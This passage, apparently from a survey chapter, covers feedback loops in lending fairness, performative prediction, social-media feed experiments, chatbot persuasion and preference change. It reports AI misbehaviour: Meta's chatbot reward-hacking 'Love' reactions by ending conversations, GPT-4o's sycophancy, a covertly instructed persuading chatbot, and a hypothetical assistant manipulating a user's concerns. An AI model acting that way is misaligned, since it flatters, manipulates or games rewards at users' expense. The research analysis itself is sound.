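Without any rule, the bank lends to the first 20% of the disadvantaged group. *Demographic parity* requires it to lend to the same share of every group. If the bank already lends to 20% of the other group, the rule changes nothing. If the rule raises the share of the disadvantaged group that gets loans to between 20% and about 62%, that group does better than without the rule. Above that, the group does worse than without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At about 82%, the gains and losses cancel and the group's average score stays the same. Above that, the average falls, which they call active harm.

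The size of the disadvantaged group also matters. The bank chooses the common share that earns it the most, so if that group is small, the share will be close to the one that suits the majority. A small group with much lower scores is therefore the most exposed to overlending.

*Equal opportunity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. It is often more cautious, but it can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. This happens when the bank already lends to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true.

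They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the average. A more cautious bank turns away more people who would benefit from a loan, so it can increase its lending further before the average score starts to fall.

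The case for a fairness rule is also stronger if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, because the bank would otherwise make too few loans to that group. Liu and colleagues suggest that, instead of following either rule, the bank could choose the lending policy that raises the group's average score the most, subject to a limit on the profit it gives up. This addresses the goal directly, but the bank would need a reliable estimate of how loans affect people, and with one it could also check whether a fairness rule was working.

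### Predictions that change what they predict

In both examples a prediction leads to a decision that affects later outcomes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an influential forecast changes the economy it describes. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one forecast will come true after its publication, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

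Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the population that results from using it, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its error on a person $Z$. An optimal model has the lowest average error on the population it creates:

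$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best one for the population that it has already created, so retraining on new data returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same formulas work for two equally large groups of borrowers who, without any prediction, would repay 70% and 30% of the time. Suppose each group's actual rate moves away from 50% by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%:

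| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before use | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has a lower average error than the stable model, even though the stable model is exactly right about both groups and the optimal model is wrong about both. Its exaggerated predictions push the groups further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (fitting the current population) from *steering* (moving the population to where errors are smaller). In this example, steering makes the weaker group repay even less often.

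Companies usually respond to such changes by retraining. In the example, the prediction for the stronger group goes from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and soon settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the population moves when the model changes by a given amount. $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training pushes the model, and $\gamma$ measures how steeply the error rises on either side of the best model. The condition therefore holds when people react mildly and one model clearly fits the data best. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

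Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so each retraining reverses the previous prediction. Traffic forecasts can behave like this if drivers crowd onto whichever road an app shows as clear.

When people react only mildly, the stable and optimal models are also close together, but they can be far apart otherwise. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to search for the optimal model directly. Using the optimal model would make matters worse for the borrowers in the table.

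### Why a stable model can still be unjust

A bank that checked the stable model in the table would find no error, because the weaker group repays 25% of the time, as the model predicts. If the bank had made no prediction, the group would have repaid 30% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces always match its predictions.

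Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining can make a group disappear from a service's users. In their example, 70% of users belong to group A, whose correct value is 1, and 30% to group B, whose correct value is 0. The model has to give everyone the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives an error of 0.09 for group A and 0.49 for group B. People leave a service that works badly for them, so A's share rises to 74%, and the next model fits A even better. Retraining settles when only group A is left and the error is zero. Accuracy improves while people leave, as it does in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues.

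In their second example, nobody leaves, but applicants can raise their scores without becoming more qualified, and one group has far more resources to do so. In response, the model raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. It then classifies everyone in the richer group correctly but only 88% of the other group. All its errors are refusals of qualified people, so the other group loses nearly a quarter of its qualified applicants because the richer group raised its scores.

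Jin and colleagues also found that common remedies, such as penalising differences in error between groups or giving more weight to the group with the higher error, can stop retraining from settling. They propose versions that keep retraining stable. Stability is useful to engineers because a system that swings back and forth is hard to monitor, but a group can do well or badly under a stable system.

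In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. If a system helps cause what it predicts, its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it treats people well.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

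Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. Their scheme is finer than the division into control, behavioural and exogenous feedback, and a single loan decision can set off all five loops:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
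|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Refused groups stop applying | Representation bias |
| Individual | The person herself | A loan pays for training and raises her income | Historical bias |
| Feature | What the system observes about her | A default lowers her credit score | Measurement bias |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank sees repayment only from people it lent to | Representation bias |
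| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate causes a default | Measurement bias |

*Representation bias* occurs when the data do not match the population. *Historical bias* occurs when the data are accurate but describe people whom earlier unfair treatment has changed. *Measurement bias* occurs when a score or label reflects the trait of interest less well for one group than for another.

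The classification helps because a remedy for one loop may do nothing about another. In policing, discarding some discovered incidents corrects the model loop, but it doesn't help if residents of a heavily patrolled district lose trust in the police and stop reporting crimes. Pagan and colleagues classify loops that involve deliberate reactions separately, as *adversarial*. If offenders move to wherever patrols are rare, the neglected district will become the more dangerous one, while the record continues to show the opposite.

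Feedback can also reduce a bias. In one simulation, a platform initially underestimated one group's interest in a video, and users' clicks gradually corrected the error. In another, users who didn't get a recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group less interested in the recommended video shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. Whether a feedback loop is harmful therefore depends on what it changes and the state it settles into.

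### Fairness over time

Fairness tests usually compare groups on a fixed dataset. *FairSense* (2025), which proposes simulating a system and its surroundings before launch, describes how a lender can pass such a test and still become unfair. People the lender refuses apply elsewhere, and each application can lower their credit score a little. A group that starts with lower scores gets more refusals, so its scores fall further. The result depends on both the lender's approval threshold and the credit agencies' scoring formula, and the lender controls only the threshold.

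Fairer lending can also cost less over time than it appears to at launch. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examined lending policies that look like the best available compromises between profit and fairness on existing data. They asked whether a fairer policy could be better for both the bank and the applicants once each policy had changed its own population. A bank loses almost nothing by lending to someone just below its break-even point. If she repays, her score rises, and lending to her the next time is profitable. The profit from her later business can more than cover the small initial loss.

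One test used American credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants and a fairness measure based only on the group with the highest refusal rate. When repaying a loan added 75 points to an applicant's credit score, every policy that gave fairness a weight below about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, did worse after one round than some fairer policy. At that weight, the score Black applicants needed fell from about 655 to 580, while the score white applicants needed stayed the same. When repaying added 150 points, the weight below which a fairer policy did better rose to 0.27.

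A different fairness measure reversed the result. When the bank had to narrow the gap between the groups' refusal rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, at one point from about 600 to 700. The profit it lost on this larger group outweighed the gain from Black applicants, and the bank did best by ignoring fairness. The finding supports lending to more people in the disadvantaged group, but not narrowing a gap by refusing others.

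These results depend heavily on how a refusal affects a person's score. In these two simulations, a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assume no change and consider the real effect small compared with that of a default. With the 50-point penalty, a person is better off with a loan than a refusal if her chance of repaying is above 44%. Without the penalty, the figure is 67%. A regulator would have to measure the effect of refusal before judging whether a fairness rule helps. Both papers use real scores but simulate what happens next, so neither shows how actual borrowers fared.

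The choice of measure can also hide harm. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, yet the bank's accuracy improved because more of the people it refused would have defaulted. A common fairness measure, which counts refusals of people who would have repaid, can similarly improve when refusals make people less able to repay. Anyone monitoring fairness over time therefore needs to track how the group is faring, including those who were refused or stopped applying, as well as the system's errors.

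### Human discretion and outside data

A police commander could object that no force works like the urn model, because she knows which districts her officers have patrolled too heavily, hears from residents, and can overrule the software. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that human decision-makers may use information from outside the system, and Ensign and colleagues note that more complex programs may use more than a count of incidents.

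Discretion changes the result. The commander could divide a fifth of the patrols evenly between North and South, whatever the record shows. If the rest go to the district with the higher record, North ends up with 90% of the recorded incidents instead of all of them. If the rest are divided in proportion to the record, the imbalance eventually disappears, because each week's data are slightly more even than the record so far. But the record has to grow 32-fold before a 60-to-40 split becomes 55 to 45, which takes about six years at ten incidents a week.

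The objection therefore refutes the prediction that patrols must end up at 100 to 0, but an unfair starting record can still do harm for years. A commander's discretion can also make things worse, because her sense of which district is dangerous comes partly from the same record. If she sends the fifth of patrols she controls to North, the record moves towards 100 to 0 even though the software allots its own patrols in proportion.

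Outside data help most when they don't depend on the system's earlier decisions. A survey that asks a random sample of residents about crime meets this condition, unlike arrest counts. A bank could look at how the people it refused loans fared with other lenders, but it would learn little if those lenders use the same scores and refuse the same people.

The remaining option is exploration. A few random patrols are easy to defend, but random bail decisions are much harder to justify, and Valdrighi and colleagues mention them as an example of the ethical concerns that exploration raises. Lending falls between the two. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues use, a random loan lowers the borrower's score by 82.5 points on average if she has a 30% chance of repaying, and raises it by almost 19 if she has a 75% chance. A bank that limited its random approvals to applicants just below its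 threshold would learn about those it is most likely to have misjudged, and by its own estimates most of them would benefit.

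## Measured effects of feeds and chatbots on their users

Many of the results so far come from simulated viewers and borrowers, whose responses the researchers wrote themselves. Experiments on real users can measure changes in the system, such as a feed promoting angrier posts or a chatbot starting to flatter, and changes in the users, such as holding a different opinion or keeping a different habit afterwards. People often confuse the two. There is much more evidence about systems, because a researcher only has to record what a feed shows or a chatbot writes.

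### X's feed in the summer of 2023

The clearest evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the ranked feed, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help.

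They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had started on the ranked feed, which is the default. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switches the algorithm on for people who had it off and one that switches it off for people who had it on.

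Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions about policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions:

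| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Agreement with Republican priorities | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The priorities in the table are issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Neither experiment changed people's party loyalty, their satisfaction with life or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinion seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

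Most participants could have changed their feed back without the researchers noticing. In the final survey, 85% said they used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension, the figure was 89%.

### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Their browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11.3% of the ranked posts and 26.7% of the chronological ones. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. The ranked posts had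 nearly five times as many likes on average as the chronological ones.

Some people who were new to the ranked feed began to follow the accounts it showed them. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had left it off. The researchers calculated that seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts that people would see in a purely chronological feed by 9 percentage points, or 60%. Users who switch the algorithm off can therefore still see posts from accounts it led them to follow.

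This also makes the inaction baseline harder to apply. A chronological feed can stand in for a system that does nothing, but only for users the ranked feed hasn't yet influenced.

After seven weeks, the newly exposed users gave much the same answers as people who had used the ranked feed all along, as one would expect if the effect builds up within weeks and then persists. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study rather than being randomly assigned to them.

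The two groups may also have reacted differently because different kinds of people chose each feed. Those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately selected it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, switching the algorithmic feed on still had a different effect from switching it off. But they concede that something they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

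Chance is a less likely explanation. The switching-off experiment had three times as many participants, and the index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. The reported significance level implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which is far from the −0.12 that a full reversal would have produced.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

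Earlier experiments had found no significant political effect. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation, political knowledge and the other main attitudes in the study did not change significantly.

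A second experiment tested whether people become more extreme when they mostly see posts from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut such posts by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. None of the eight attitude measures changed, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. In a third experiment, which Iyer (2023) summarises in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feed. This didn't reduce polarisation either, though participants seemed to end up knowing less about the news.

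Prior exposure could explain why these results differ from those on X. The people in Guess and colleagues' study were already using the default ranked feeds, so the study could only test switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. If Facebook's ranking had influenced which pages users followed and which groups they joined, those choices would have remained when the feed became chronological. Nobody has tested this on Facebook, and it would be hard to find people who had never used the ranked feed, as a direct test would require.

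The two sets of results also agree in part. Affective polarisation did not change on Facebook, on Instagram or in either experiment on X. On X, people's opinions of current events and priorities did change, which may be easier to shift in a few weeks than a lifelong dislike of the other party. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which researchers changed how users felt about the parties by moving posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the ranked feed.

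Other explanations are possible. X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, users and politics. Iyer lists several cautions from the Meta researchers, including that three months may be too short and that participants' friends still used ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. Participants who lost the ranked feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them replaced one recommender with another. Iyer adds that Meta's outside observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but thought the company's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

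If the effect comes from the accounts users follow, leaving a platform should do more than switching off its algorithm. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott and colleagues (2024) had thousands of users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook may have reduced users' reported support for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues point out that the result missed the significance threshold Allcott's team had set in advance. The result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because deactivation also removes friends, groups and advertising.

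### Did a ranking program learn to change opinions?

None of these experiments shows that a system had an incentive to influence its users. The experiment on X shows that one deployed ranking policy influenced people, compared with a chronological feed. To say that a system has an influence incentive is to make a claim about every policy that maximises its objective, and the researchers had no access to X's objective and could test only the policy in use. The result is also not evidence of reinforcement learning, because a ranker trained only to predict the next click could produce the same shift.

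The conservative tilt could have arisen in at least three ways. First, posts by conservative activists may get more replies and likes, so a ranker optimized for engagement promotes them regardless of their effect on readers. Second, the company may have adjusted the ranking on purpose. Gauthier and colleagues accept that results may depend on a platform's owner, though they also cite research that found a right-wing tilt in the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. Third, the ranker may have learned that people who become more conservative use X more. Only in this third case would the system earn reward by changing opinions.

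Use of X rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on, but livelier posts alone could explain that. The engagement data therefore can't show whether the change in opinion was itself rewarding. To show that, a study would have to find that people whose views had shifted later used X more because of the shift.

Much of the other research on X describes what the ranking promotes rather than how it affects users. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users, which found that the algorithm favours posts that provoke anger and that replies in particular make them more visible. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also asked users how each post made them feel about the two political sides. Posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking made people feel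 better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. But a reaction to one post can fade by the next, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the ranking has a lasting effect on attitudes.

### Meta's reward for "Love" reactions

Chatbot companies can vary the reward itself, which outside researchers can't do with X's feed. Meta did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using a model that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a heart emoji. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Meta chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher.

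Training worked by selection. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, a scoring model picked the best one, and training made such answers more likely. Separate scoring models judged helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the Love reward, then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of them, with at least a million prompts for each version:

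| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

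The gains in Love reactions were 9.7% and 28%. They look large because the starting rate is so low; the 28% gain is 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the team assigned users at random but calculated it as if every prompt were independent. A few people who give many hearts could therefore have a large influence on the result.

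The helpfulness score fell further as the weight on Love increased, by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a model trained on comparisons between answers and has no natural zero, but the direction is clear. Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both versions. The researchers write in their introduction that the chatbot gained up to 28% more hearts while remaining as helpful and safe, but their own figures don't support this.

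Training on the Love reward also led to reward hacking in a product with real users. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both versions trained on the reward learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot replied with a fond farewell each time. Ending conversations also worked against the reason for choosing the signal, which was to bring people back.

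Because only the weight on Love differed, the trial is strong evidence that a reward based on approval changed the chatbot. It is almost no evidence that the chatbot changed its users, since people whose tastes stayed the same would also give more hearts to a more cheerful chatbot. The trial results don't include whether users returned more often. The team also did not measure loneliness, mood or reliance on the chatbot, although the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such effects would matter most. Meta's internal review board had judged the study to pose minimal risk.

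### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem arose by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

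The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users may rate agreeable answers more highly, the company thought the new reward had probably amplified the problem. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsened it in some cases. This account is plausible, and OpenAI had the best access to the facts, but it published no comparison that varied one change at a time, as Meta's trial did, so the share of the problem that came from the ratings is unknown.

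Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that learns to please people in ways that don't help them will score better on a test like this. The ratings had also been used as a reward in training, so the test had little chance of exposing what was wrong with that reward.

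Some of the staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about its tone and style than explicitly about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

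OpenAI's account of the episode describes what the model did and why that was risky, but does not measure the effects on the people who talked to it. The episode is often described as harmful to users, and some may well have been harmed. A person in a fragile state who hears for several days that an impulsive plan is brilliant could act on it. Rolling back the model restored its earlier behaviour, but nobody knows whether the episode had changed its users.

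### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One field experiment measured effects on people but tested a different danger, that a company might quietly instruct its chatbot to push a political opinion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The voters had four weeks to get used to the service before the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

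One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Another used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to do this only in passing, when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about universal basic income.

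The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about 1, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the subject because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% had still not encountered basic income by the end.

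The rarity of the covert arguments can't fully explain their small effect. Adjusting for people the arguments never reached doubles the estimate to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

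Timing also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions about basic income immediately after it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, which gives some idea of how fast such effects fade. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, which is still six times that of the covert arguments, though not ten.

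Covert persuasion had small drawbacks for the provider. On average, users in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Each difference was less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and neither trust in the service nor actual use fell measurably. The researchers were paying participants to use the chatbot, so their use is weak evidence of what ordinary customers would do.

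These results help explain why laboratory studies sound much more alarming. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds, and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. Its advantage came largely from supplying a lot of information quickly, which a chatbot can't do if it has to fit a single remark into a conversation about household bills. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world, where he sees no evidence of it. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders can't see most conversations with chatbots.

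### Why weak political persuasion doesn't clear the sycophantic chatbot

The eight-week experiment doesn't rule out that chatbots change people. The covert chatbot followed written instructions and had not been trained to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that such training can make a model more persuasive and that a determined company could argue more forcefully than they did. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded.

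Sycophancy can also occur in almost any conversation, whereas basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's. It pushes people further in a direction they already favour, while the covert chatbot had to argue against their existing views. People resist contradiction more than praise, so sycophancy is probably harder to notice and less likely to drive users away. Neither Meta's trial nor OpenAI's account addresses whether weeks of sycophancy make people more stubborn, more impulsive or more dependent. A trial like that of Velez and colleagues, with a flattering chatbot in place of a political one, could answer that question.

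### Changes that a comparison between users can miss

The feed experiments and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion all compare group averages, which can hide large changes in a few people. A mean shift of 0.034 standard deviations could come from everyone moving very slightly, or from 2% of people moving by 1.7 standard deviations while the rest did not change. Velez and colleagues looked for differences between groups such as heavy and light users and found few clear ones, but this method can identify vulnerable people only if the researchers have recorded what makes them vulnerable. In the simulations of language models trained on approval, the harm fell on a small minority of vulnerable users.

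A comparison between users also misses any effect that reaches both groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what everyone can read. This is exogenous feedback, as when video makers adapt to a recommender. Suppose activists on X had learned from its ranking, over several years, to write angrier posts. A user who switched to the chronological feed in 2023 would still have received those posts from the accounts she followed. Both groups in the experiment would have been angrier, with no difference between them.

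*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the same objection to the Meta studies, which changed the feeds of scattered individuals while the rest of the platform stayed the same. A null result for those individuals can't rule out a large effect from changing everyone's feed, though the objection doesn't show that the effect is large. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for some entire communities and not others, then track what people in both groups write and believe.

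## When changing people's preferences is wrong

A measured change in someone's preferences doesn't by itself show that a system has wronged them. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed changed people's political opinions, but a good history teacher may change them more. A teacher who gives a bored pupil a taste for poetry changes what the pupil wants, and a therapist who helps a man stop despising himself changes how he judges his own life, yet few people object to either.

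The scores a system learns from can't determine whether changing someone's preferences is wrong. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist, has the same scores as Diana, whom a trainer nudges off the couch, yet most people would protect Bob and many would nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, so if both intuitions are right, it gets one case wrong. A better questionnaire might pick up the difference, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn everything that matters into a score. If they are right, the difference must depend on something else, such as whose judgement counts or how the change came about.

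### Which self should judge

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she then tells it to forget the plan and order a burger, the assistant must override either the preference she had when she made the plan or the one she has now. Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for her eventual satisfaction could do worse by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minded what she ate. She would be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

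Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of a person's earlier, present and later "selves", meaning the same person with the outlook she has at each time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that what he most wanted between the ages of 7 and 24 was to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He did stop, without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. Most people find it hard to believe that the old desire gave him a reason to write poems in middle age. But if a desire stops giving him reasons because it is past, it is hard to explain why a future desire, which he doesn't have now either, should count as much as a present one.

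The problem is harder for values. Parfit uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who prizes sex, spontaneity and risk, and knows that in twenty years he will prize security, status and wealth. To give both outlooks equal weight, he would have to honour values he now finds worthless. Parfit concludes that people have to act on what they now believe about values. Someone who expects to grow wiser should defer to her later view, but Parfit argues that she has then in effect already adopted it. Someone who expects to be corrupted should trust her earlier view. Judgement does often decline, and Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

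This argument concerns a person deciding about his own life. A recommender has no convictions to act on, and it can change the outlook of the person it serves, so its designer has to decide which outlook it should serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet example to show why this is hard. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10. In Parfit's example the desire faded by itself, whereas Derek would lose his by fulfilling it. The assistant would make Derek miserable by serving his current ambition, but it can't serve the preferences he would have as a poet without denying him what he now wants most.

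An idealised Derek, who is calm, impartial and fully informed, could tell whether a change in his preferences was growth or corruption. But nobody can reach that state, so a designer cannot consult him. If she guesses at his answer, she may well attribute her own opinions to him.

### Normative ambiguity and eight ways to resolve it

Carroll and colleagues call a setting *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the scores of every cognitive state the person could reach. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total score that a person with outlook $\theta$ would be expected to give to the results of policy $\pi$. The setting is ambiguous if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

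$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every outlook } \theta \text{ she could reach}.$$

Here each $\theta$ scores the whole history, including the steps at which the person has a different outlook. The best policy is never to show Bob conspiracy theories according to the ordinary Bob's scores, and always to show them according to the converted Bob's. Selves can differ in how much they like the options without creating ambiguity if they agree on the best policy.

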